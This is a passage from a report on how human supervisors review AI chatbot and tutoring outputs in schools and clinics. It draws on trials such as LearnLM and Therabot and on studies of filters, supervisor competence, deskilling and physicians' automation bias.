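### Approval before delivery in five British schools

The LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi (2025) took this cautious approach in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Their trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, who used Eedi's mathematics platform in class. LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching.

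The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints when they got a question wrong, and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. The platform then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts. The researchers told them to revise a draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves. Pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of session.

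Judged by the four questions, most of these messages did not need approval. A wrong number in a maths hint does little harm, and the next message can correct it. But the pupils were children, and the researchers had a tutor check every message, citing known risks of generative AI such as invented facts.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited. The often-quoted figure of 76% also counts drafts in which a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Among the 926 drafts that tutors changed, the main reasons were:

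- pacing (44.3%), typically because LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who had already found the answer and wanted to move on;
- factual or contextual clarity (33.6%);
- tone or persona (19.5%).

Only five of the 926 contained factual errors. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and in another it put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence. The researchers found no harmful content.

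The count of five errors is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because it comes from a review, after the trial, of only the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Any error that a tutor missed in the 2,691 approved drafts, by not reading the draft or by reading it too quickly, would not have been counted. The researchers report the five as 0.1% of all drafts, but that is the true error rate only if the approved drafts contained no errors. The share of errors that tutors caught is also unknown, because all five known errors are ones that a tutor had already changed.

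Most of what the tutors changed was neither false nor dangerous, so a count of errors would leave it out. They could often see the problem only by following the conversation. One tutor said that pupils "just got frustrated" with the questioning, so she overrode it. Another liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

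Pupils learned at least as much with supervised LearnLM as with a tutor alone. The table gives the researchers' estimates, adjusted for each pupil's performance before the trial. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. Given the data and the statistical model, each range has a 95% chance of containing the true figure.

| Share of pupils who correctly answered | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
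|---|---|---|---|
| the same question at the second attempt | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| any later question in the same unit | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| the first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

The last row is the most interesting because it shows whether pupils could apply what they had learned to a new topic. Pupils taught by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those taught by a tutor alone, with an interval of −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the advantage was real. This result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and the two organisations that ran it had built the product.

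Pupils in the trial received LearnLM's drafts only after a tutor had approved them, so the results reflect the work of LearnLM and the tutor together. The trial therefore cannot show how well LearnLM would do unsupervised, whether AI tutors are safe on their own, or how much the supervision added. Without supervision, pupils would have received the 926 messages that tutors thought they could improve, and they might have learned less. Some might have learned more, because the tutors often cut short questions that were frustrating but sound.

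Approval slowed the conversations down, with supervised sessions averaging 5.1 minutes, against 3.9 for a tutor alone. But in a small simulation after the trial, tutors kept about 3.5 supervised conversations going at once, compared with 2.3 when they wrote everything themselves. A pupil at a school desk can tolerate a short wait for each reply. Mathematics also suits approval because a tutor can usually see at once whether a message is right. The researchers doubt that their results carry over to subjects such as history or literature.

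A larger trial followed in spring 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involves 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks, and the company promised results for summer 2026. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, describes four groups. One receives fixed content, one receives human tutoring, and two receive AI tutoring. In one of the AI groups, the model also gets information about the pupil's earlier performance and misconceptions. Each pupil stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is a standardised test from another company, so the trial can measure lasting effects better than the first trial could. But a tutor reviews every message before delivery in both AI groups, so the results will not show how the tool performs alone.

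### Who watched Therabot, and when

Choosing when a person should review the output was harder in Dartmouth's trial of Therabot. The participants were adults with mental health conditions who could write to the chatbot at any hour, and its worst possible error was much more serious than an arithmetic mistake.

In the trial, published in March 2025, the team randomly assigned 210 people with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either the Therabot app (106 people) or a waiting list (104). The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. According to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the team excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Therabot ran on adapted versions of Falcon-7B and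 LLaMA-2-70B, which are now several generations old.

*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, The Mental Elf's summary of the published paper, reports that users' scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, fell by an average of 6.13 points after four weeks and 7.93 after eight. In the waiting-list group, they fell by 2.63 and 4.22. A fall of five points is clinically meaningful. At four weeks, the difference between the groups was 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37). These differences are conventionally considered large, but the intervals are wide.

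John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the trial, pointed out that it compared the app with no treatment. In The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, he says it is unclear whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have produced similar effects. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, replied that the comparison was reasonable because most people with these conditions are not in treatment. The trial also has the same limit as LearnLM's on the question of supervision, because everyone who used the app used a supervised version.

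Accounts conflict on whether people reviewed Therabot's messages before or after they were sent. According to The Star, a human reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. According to The Mental Elf, trained staff supervised all the responses "post-transmission" and contacted the participant if a response had been inappropriate. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, but does not make clear whether he did so before or after they were sent.

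Review after delivery is much more likely than approval beforehand. The Mental Elf's account, which summarises the paper directly, fits the 13 corrections in the summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. If staff had approved each message first, they would have changed the inappropriate responses before participants read them, leaving nothing to correct with participants afterwards. Users also wrote in the middle of the night and had conversations in real time, which would have been hard if every reply had waited for approval.

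If this is right, replies in the Therabot trial were reviewed after patients received them, although people sometimes describe the trial as using approval before delivery. At least 13 inappropriate replies reached patients, and the protection came from someone reading those replies and contacting the patients. This helps less the longer the delay, because a patient may act on bad advice about medication within hours.

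The other 15 interventions responded to safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. In these cases the patient's own messages showed the danger, which would have existed even if Therabot had answered perfectly. A supervisor who checks only outputs could approve a flawless reply containing a crisis line number and not notice that the patient needed a phone call. Michael Heinz, the first author, similarly concluded that a team must be able to step in, "possibly right away", both when a patient is in danger and when the software goes wrong.

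The obstacle to having the team approve every reply instead is the third question, since a qualified person would have had to be awake and free whenever a user wrote. The total work would have been manageable. At 20 seconds for each of roughly 26,000 replies, it would have taken about 144 hours over the eight weeks, or less than three hours a day.

### How other chatbot studies handled monitoring

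Therabot's supervision was unusually thorough. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries, the latest from 2025. They name seven systems that people monitored to some extent during delivery, including one whose researchers only stayed in contact with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

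The systems that had monitoring used it at different points. ExpandXR lets first responders with post-traumatic stress practise feared situations with AI characters in augmented reality. A therapist watches the whole session live and can make it less intense or stop it. This provides a safeguard but saves no therapist time. Clinicians in Britain's National Health Service monitored conversations with Limbic Care, a chatbot that supported patients between group therapy sessions. Moderators of two other chatbots, Clare R and Emohaa, reviewed content that software had flagged.

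A study that reports no monitoring may still have had some. Several of the 21 were also prototypes or single-session experiments, which had less to monitor than a month of therapy. But the studies reported so little about harm that unmonitored failures could easily have gone unnoticed. Olisaeloka and colleagues found only two studies with a formal process for recording adverse events, and none that defined an adverse event. Researchers found one failure by testing for it, when HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot built on GPT-3.5, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

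Claims of "expert oversight" need careful reading. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 reports on chatbots that offer psychological support to people with cancer. Fifteen described some human or expert oversight, but this included experts who had written or checked material during development. Shen and colleagues warn that this does not mean clinicians monitored 15 systems. Only eight reports described a crisis procedure. A hospital that is offered a chatbot "with expert oversight" should ask when an expert sees a message, and whether the patient has already seen it by then.

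### Filters and the decision to involve a person

Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that services outside a trial can review every message. They suggest that software sort the conversations and send the riskier ones to a person. The value of this compromise depends on what the filter looks for and what happens to the messages it flags.

A system can respond to a flag in at least three ways. In a Belgian study, software that detected a high-risk topic bypassed ChatGPT and gave a fixed answer with the numbers of crisis lines. That answer is instant and predictable, but no person is involved. Alternatively, the system can hold the flagged output until a supervisor has dealt with it, which amounts to approval before delivery for a small share of outputs. Or it can deliver the output and alert a supervisor, who steps in afterwards. Vendors may call both of the last two "human review of flagged content",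 but only a hold can stop a faulty message before it is delivered.

*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a design in which automated checks determine which outputs a person must review before release. In its example, software rewrites a doctor's medication instructions in plain language for patients with, for instance, a cognitive disability. If the dose or timing does not match the structured medication data, a safety warning is missing, or the text is too hard to read, a reviewer must resolve the problem before the patient receives the text. Other staff monitor overall figures, such as how often the checks send texts for review, and adjust the thresholds. The paper reports no user study, so how well the design works is unknown. Checking each text against a record of what it should say is worth copying, but a filter for open-ended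 therapy has no such record to use.

In two pilots of mental health chatbots, the number of alerts did not show whether the filter worked. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated alert. Staff reviewed all the alerts within two hours and found that none required them to contact the participant. This shows that a team can respond fairly quickly, though two hours is a long time in an emergency. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor the exchanges and would have received an alert about harmful content, but no such alert occurred. The chatbot may never have written anything harmful, or the filter may have been unable to recognise harm.

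Woebot, a commercial therapy chatbot, had the most elaborate filters in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues. One classifier screened what users wrote, and others screened the replies for hate, sexual violence and self-harm. Before the trial, the developers tested the system with up to 42 invented users and found no violations, but in two weeks of real use they recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover. None caused serious harm. Filters for hate, sexual violence and self-harm are not designed to catch a cheerful remark about a hangover, even though it could be a bad thing to say to someone who drinks too much.

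The LearnLM trial supports the same conclusion. Tutors changed 926 drafts, of which a filter for harmful content would have flagged none and a perfect fact-checker would have flagged five. An organisation that replaces approval with a filter should therefore expect to lose most of the improvements its supervisors made, and should decide whether it can do without them.

### Three options for the invented clinic

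The options can be compared using the invented anxiety service, whose chatbot sends 3,600 messages a day, 36 of them faulty. A supervisor who spends 20 seconds on each message notices 60% of the faulty ones she reviews. Suppose the clinic can also buy a filter (its figures are invented too) that flags 5% of all messages, including 70% of the faulty ones. The system holds each flagged message until a supervisor has reviewed it.

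| Option | Messages reviewed a day | Supervisor time a day | Faulty messages among those reviewed | Faults stopped before delivery | Faults found after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything before delivery | 3,600 | 20 hours | 36 | about 22 | 0 |
| Review flagged messages before delivery | 180 | 1 hour | about 25 | about 15 | 0 |
| Audit a random 10% after delivery | 360 | 2 hours | about 4 | 0 | about 2 |

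The filter seems efficient, since it stops about two-thirds as many faults as full approval in a twentieth of the time. About one in seven of the messages the supervisor sees is faulty, compared with one in a hundred if she reads everything, so she has more reason to stay alert and may notice more than 60% of the faults in what she reads. Patients also get 95% of their messages immediately. Under full approval, a message would arrive for review every 24 seconds even if patients wrote at a steady rate all day and night, and the queue would soon grow on a busy evening.

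But of the 21 faulty messages that still reach patients under the second option, a supervisor saw and approved about 10. With more time, better information or better training, she might have caught those. The filter let the other 11 through without anyone seeing them. Nothing the clinic does for its supervisors will stop these 11, because even a supervisor who never missed a fault could stop only the 25 faulty messages that the filter sent her.

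The 11 are unlikely to be a random selection. Filters are best at finding what their makers thought of, such as words connected with suicide. The message that praises a patient for eating lightly would probably pass, because it reads like encouragement. If the worst faults in the service look like that one, stopping 15 faults a day may do little to reduce the most serious risk. The clinic could set the filter to flag more messages. If flagging 20% of them included 90% of the faults, review would take four hours a day and stop about 19 faults. About four would still pass unseen, and they would be the ones the software rates as least suspicious.

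The audit is useful even though it seems the worst choice on these figures, since it takes two hours and stops no faulty messages. Because the supervisor picks messages at random, she can find kinds of fault that nobody has thought to filter for. The clinic can then change the chatbot or the filter and warn the patients concerned. At two faults a day, the audit finds about 60 in a month, enough to show whether the same mistake recurs.

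This clinic should combine the options according to the four questions. A proposal to end a patient's treatment could do serious harm and can easily wait, so none should go ahead until a psychologist has approved it with the patient's record open. If a patient mentions suicide, a person should take over the conversation immediately, however good the chatbot's reply is. Ordinary exercise messages can go out at once unless the filter flags them.

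The clinic should then audit a random sample of the messages that the filter did not flag. Checking the flagged ones again would reveal only the supervisor's mistakes. A 10% sample is 342 messages a day and takes just under two hours to review. It would contain about one faulty message a day, and the supervisor would find about 18 in four weeks. Since she reads one in ten of the unflagged messages and notices 60% of the faults, finding 18 would mean that the filter had missed about 300 faulty messages that went to patients in that time.

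## Choosing supervisors and giving them authority

A clinic that has decided when its chatbot's messages will be reviewed must also choose who reviews them. The laws described earlier mostly require a licence or "competence", but a licensed psychologist can still lack knowledge required for the job. She may also lack the authority to act on what she knows, or gradually lose the skill the clinic chose her for.

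### Three kinds of competence

A supervisor needs to know the intervention well enough to deliver it unaided. Suppose the anxiety chatbot tells a patient who is afraid of lifts that if the fear gets too strong, he can step out at the next floor and try again another day. Exposure therapy, a standard treatment for such fears, has patients stay with what they fear, and a patient who leaves when the fear is at its height learns that escape brings relief. A therapist who has practised exposure therapy would rewrite the message, but a counsellor who has only read about it might well approve it because it sounds kind and sensible.

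She also needs to understand the recipient's situation. *Strategic Governance of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Algorithm Development* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes how a physician used AI to write instructions for parents whose child is having a febrile seizure, a convulsion brought on by fever. Two outside paediatric specialists reviewed the finished instructions and found no critical safety errors, but one of them, an emergency physician, doubted that parents could carry out some of the steps under stress. A reviewer who checked only whether the instructions were medically correct would miss this problem.

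Finally, she needs to know how the tool tends to go wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews of AI note-taking software that found omissions, statements attributed to the wrong person and subtle inventions. Such software might summarise a therapy session accurately but leave out the patient's remark that she has stopped taking her antidepressant. A colleague who relies on the summary and does not know that the software can omit things will check the sentences it contains and find nothing wrong.

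This knowledge is probably the scarcest of the three. According to van Zyl, most psychologists have a limited understanding of AI tools, gained mainly from the media and advertising. The specialists who checked AI-graded tests for Faas and colleagues asked to know more about the system's abilities. They preferred to look for wrongly awarded points where they knew the system was weak, rather than check every answer.

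Supervisors cannot learn all of a tool's faults through experience, because some are invisible in single cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a problem clinicians had not noticed in routine use. The organisation should therefore give every supervisor a list of known faults from its tests, audits and incident reports. Supervisors will then know where to look, though even doctors trained in the limits of AI can still follow its wrong advice.

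A clinic can check the three kinds of competence separately when it recruits. It can ask a candidate to answer some patients' messages without the tool, to explain what she would want to know about each patient before replying, and to review some of the tool's outputs that contain typical faults. If nobody passes all three tests, two people can share the work, as long as each knows which faults the other is looking for.

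### Nineteen interventions in one day

Ahn and Kim also recorded what their expert did. On 25 July 2025 a single physician with more than ten years' experience produced the seizure instructions in about 245 minutes. Four AI services gathered information, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the drafts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 criticised them. The physician logged 19 interventions:

- clinical judgement, such as changing the medical content: 8;
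- safety review, such as adding a warning: 5;
- making the text clearer or simpler for parents: 3;
- changing the instructions to the AI: 2.

These add up to 18, and the paper does not account for the nineteenth.

In one intervention, a draft let parents give a prescribed emergency medicine, such as diazepam, if a seizure lasted more than five minutes. The physician changed it to have them call 911 first and get instructions. This was a judgement about risk, and another doctor might have decided differently, since a parent who already has the medicine may lose time on the phone. Ahn and Kim list liability among the reasons for the change.

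The classification is weak evidence about what supervisors in general contribute. Ahn, the paper's first author, was the physician, had invented the method, and classified the interventions afterwards without anyone checking. The paper acknowledges this. Another physician might have intervened at different points. The categories also overlap, since the diazepam change could count as clinical judgement or as safety review. By Ahn's count, 13 of the 19 interventions drew on medical expertise, which fits the idea that supervisors must be able to do the work themselves.

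The study also compared this process with a fully automated one, which took about 68 minutes. The automated system's own AI critics found 17 problems in its result, nine of them high-priority. But nobody ran the same critics on the physician's final version, so the comparison does not show how many problems the physician prevented. Some of the improvements also came from Claude, which made 16 suggestions about the first draft. The physician adopted 14 of them, including both that concerned safety.

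The physician made only five of the 19 interventions during the final review. She made the other 14 earlier, while choosing sources, resolving conflicts between them and reworking the draft. A supervisor who receives only the finished text might catch the same problems, but would have to do so without having seen which sources disagreed.

### Refusing, stopping and reaching the recipient

A supervisor's competence is of little use if she cannot act on it, so she needs the authority to take some actions without asking permission.

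The supervisor must be able to refuse an output. If the clinic requires her approval before delivery but the software sends messages automatically after two minutes, any message she is too busy to read in that time goes out unapproved. She also needs a way to replace a refused message, such as writing a reply herself, because otherwise an anxious patient gets no answer.

The supervisor must be able to stop the tool, preferably in part as well as completely, because she is unlikely to shut it down for everyone over one bad reply. The clinic could let her pause a single conversation, turn off one kind of output, such as medication advice, or shut down the whole service. Someone senior should be on call to deal with the consequences, but the supervisor should not need their consent to act.

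The supervisor must also be able to reach the recipient. Therabot's staff could correct its bad advice because they could contact the participants. A clinic needs its patients' phone numbers, their consent to being called, and a rule for what to do if nobody answers. Reaching recipients may be impossible for published material such as the seizure instructions. If a reviewer finds an error a month after release, she can correct the text but may have no way of knowing which parents read the old version.

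Finally, none of this should count against the supervisor. Judging supervisors by speed can penalize careful review, even if nobody intends it to. In the invented clinic, a supervisor needs an hour to read the 180 messages that the filter flags each day, and she finds about 15 faulty ones. If each correction takes three more minutes, she finishes in an hour and 45 minutes. A colleague who approves all 180 after the same 20-second look finishes in an hour. A manager who compares only messages per hour will conclude that the colleague is much more productive.

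Direct evidence on such pressure is scarce. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held in 2024 with seven German hospital physicians about an AI system that recommended antibiotics for sepsis. Some expected that savings from AI could lead to cost pressure on doctors, and one imagined that health insurers would favour "listening to AI". A few said they would doubt their own competence if the system disagreed with them. Most did not expect to lose autonomy. The interviews were short, meant mainly to test the questions, and about what might happen, so they do not show whether anyone was penalised for refusing.

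At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks before the partial meltdown in 1979, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. Elish (2019) suggests in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the plant's hierarchy may have kept worried operators from raising concerns. A clinic can reduce this risk by stating in writing that supervisors may slow or stop the service, and by examining approvals as closely as refusals.

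### Reviewers who work for the vendor

A clinic without enough psychologists may buy supervision along with the chatbot, so the company that sells the tool also employs the people who check it. One advantage is that these reviewers see the tool's faults across many customers, and may recognise within a day a problem that a single clinic would take months to notice.

A vendor's reviewers are weaker on the other kinds of competence and on independence. A reviewer may not have the patient's record, and she may never have treated patients like this clinic's. If she stops the tool, she costs her employer money and tells a customer that the product is faulty. Even an honest reviewer may come to see a recurring fault as a minor quirk. The clinic's own supervisors also have conflicts of interest, since they want to get through the queue quickly, but a clinic usually has less reason to protect the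 product's reputation.

The seizure study shows how a company can add an outside check. Its authors' affiliations include two companies, MoDoc AI and Mobile Doctor, and the physician who supervised the work had invented the method. The two outside specialists were the main protection against bias, and their answers were anonymised before analysis. But they saw only the finished instructions, so they could not judge what the physician had missed or changed before then.

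A clinic that relies on a vendor's reviewers should therefore keep some control. The contract can give the clinic every record of what the reviewers changed, let its own psychologist audit a random sample, and require the vendor to report serious faults found at other customers. It should give the clinic's psychologist the power to stop the tool even if the vendor's reviewers disagree.

### Blame and redress

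If a faulty message harms a patient, people will ask who approved it. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility even if she had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

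Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main examples. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse. But they acted on false information from a control room that others had designed, in a plant whose managers had skimped on maintenance. News reports and parts of the official inquiry nevertheless emphasized human error.

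A psychologist who approves a chatbot's message without seeing the patient's record is also relying on an incomplete display that someone else designed. If the clinic only disciplines her, the next supervisor will have the same screen and make the same mistake. However, Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents that she chose to illustrate a pattern. They do not show how often courts or employers blame supervisors unfairly, and none comes from health care.

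The main reply is that an injured patient needs somebody to turn to. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sets out the roles that a human in an automated process may play, so that regulators can choose among them. One role is accountability, where the human is there so that someone can be held liable or morally responsible. Sánchez likewise contrasts unaided medical reasoning, for which an identified, licensed clinician is accountable, with AI support, where accountability is spread over developers, the organisations that use the system and individual users. For a patient, this can mean that every party blames another. The law review article *Humans Outside the Loop* adds that contractual limits on liability make injured people less likely to recover any compensation.

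But the reply shows only that someone must answer to the patient, not that it should be the person who happened to review the message. A psychologist on a salary could rarely compensate a seriously injured patient anyway. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. *Humans in the Loop* also describes the role of a "stand-in", whose presence is supposed to prove that someone has dealt with the risks, whether or not she has any real power. If a clinic names such a person as responsible, the patient gains hardly any protection.

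The clinic can give both sides most of what they want by separating two jobs. A senior person, such as the medical director, answers to patients for the whole service and can change its staffing, its software and the time allowed for review. The supervisor answers for how she carried out her own reviews. Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor's responsibility depends on what she was able to know and do, so the clinic should record what her screen showed, how long she had and whether she had asked for more. This record can help defend a careful supervisor or show that one was careless.

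Fear of blame can also distort the review. A supervisor who expects blame for any harm but gets no credit for quick help has a reason to refer every doubtful case to the emergency services. This may be wise in a single case, but if she does it routinely, patients will stop trusting the advice and emergency departments will fill up with people who did not need to come.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor who could deliver an intervention unaided when hired may be less able to do so after two years of checking a tool's work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies marks suspicious spots on the video while the doctor watches, and is not generative.

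Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021, then used it on some examination dates but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

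The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The patients before and after differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but others may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. In expert reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

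A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
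|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's change from the first column to the last was statistically significant. Of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. This is reassuring but imprecise, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

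The two studies may also both be right. The Norwegian researchers measured unaided performance after removing the AI, while the Polish researchers measured it when the doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Supervisors would still be at risk, because they keep working with the tool, as the Polish doctors did.

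Other evidence is inconclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long time. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study. In discussing psychologists, van Zyl relies largely on findings from other fields, including the Polish result. Spotting a growth on video is also a different skill from noticing a bad idea in a therapy message, and nobody knows how far the result applies to that task.

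### Keeping supervisors in practice

The possibility is serious enough to justify low-effort precautions, even though none of these colonoscopy studies tested a way to prevent the loss. The simplest is for supervisors to keep treating some patients without the tool. In the invented clinic, a psychologist could supervise the chatbot four days a week and see her own patients on the fifth. This would also keep her familiar with what patients say when they aren't typing to a chatbot.

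Unaided practice alone may not preserve supervisors' skills. In the Polish study, doctors still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without AI after it was introduced. If the AI did cause the decline, doing nearly half of the work unaided was not enough to prevent it. A clinic therefore also has to measure clinicians' performance directly, both with AI and without it, as Sánchez recommends. Every few months, the clinic could give each supervisor a set of patients' messages to answer without the chatbot and have a colleague rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. If a supervisor's ratings fall, she needs more time with her own patients.

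Trainees need a different precaution, because they may never acquire the skill. Van Zyl warns that interns who accept AI recommendations without doing their own thorough examination may fail to develop basic clinical judgement. In colonoscopy, by contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, but their retrospective study included only six doctors. Until there is better evidence, a clinic should let people supervise only the forms of therapy they have already delivered themselves.

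### Guidance from professional bodies

According to Pedersen and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI. It covers "algorithm aversion", the reluctance to use a system's advice even when it is good. Supervisors' training should address both this reluctance and excessive trust. Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation on whether to use AI detection in colonoscopy, because the evidence on long-term outcomes such as deaths from cancer was too uncertain.

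Neither document is much help to a clinic choosing someone to supervise a therapy chatbot. Van Zyl argues that safeguards, practitioner education and regulation in psychology still need urgent development. But psychologists could borrow colonoscopy's practice of checking doctors' performance against a target. American endoscopists aim to find adenomas in 35% of examinations, and Zhou's unit monitors each doctor's rate and helps those who fall behind. Therapy has no measure as simple as an adenoma count, so psychologists who wanted a similar standard would first have to agree on what a competent unaided reply looks like.

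## How experts come to approve wrong outputs

A skilled therapist with the power to refuse any message can still approve messages she would never have written herself. Researchers have measured this tendency in doctors, mostly by putting deliberate errors into a tool's output and counting how many the doctors approve.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Many American patients can write to their doctors through a website or app called a patient portal. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer these messages. The software drafts a reply, and a doctor edits or approves it before it goes out.

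Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation, which they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to a summary, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies. The physicians could change each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a fault:

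- one misspelt the name of a medicine;
- one gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

Each of the four faults was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the faults, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians noticed that the draft had overlooked ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment.

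Some physicians who missed a fault had edited the draft. At least 65% missed each fault, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so at least 20%, or four of the 20, must have changed the draft and left the fault in. A physician might have added a kind sentence to the reply about the stomach bug. An organisation that follows the British ICO's guidance and counts how often reviewers change the output would take such an edit as a sign of genuine review.

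Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Nineteen physicians had sent at least one draft with a fault in it, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. Their opinion was understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and they had not noticed most of the faults in the other four. A clinic therefore can't use its reviewers' opinions to find out whether its review works.

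In the invented anxiety service, supervisors catch 60% of the faulty messages they review. If they did only as well as these physicians, they would catch about 12 of the day's 36 faulty messages under full approval instead of 22, and the other 24 would reach patients.

The simulation measures how well the physicians' approval worked as a safeguard. All of them worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves, and the simulation doesn't measure how far the drafts worsened their judgement.

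### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Those physicians may not have known how such tools fail. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, from June to August 2025, with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other 22. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the participants in both groups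 did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. A second score covered only the first-choice diagnosis. According to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, so this second score is not the share of correct diagnoses.

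| Score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
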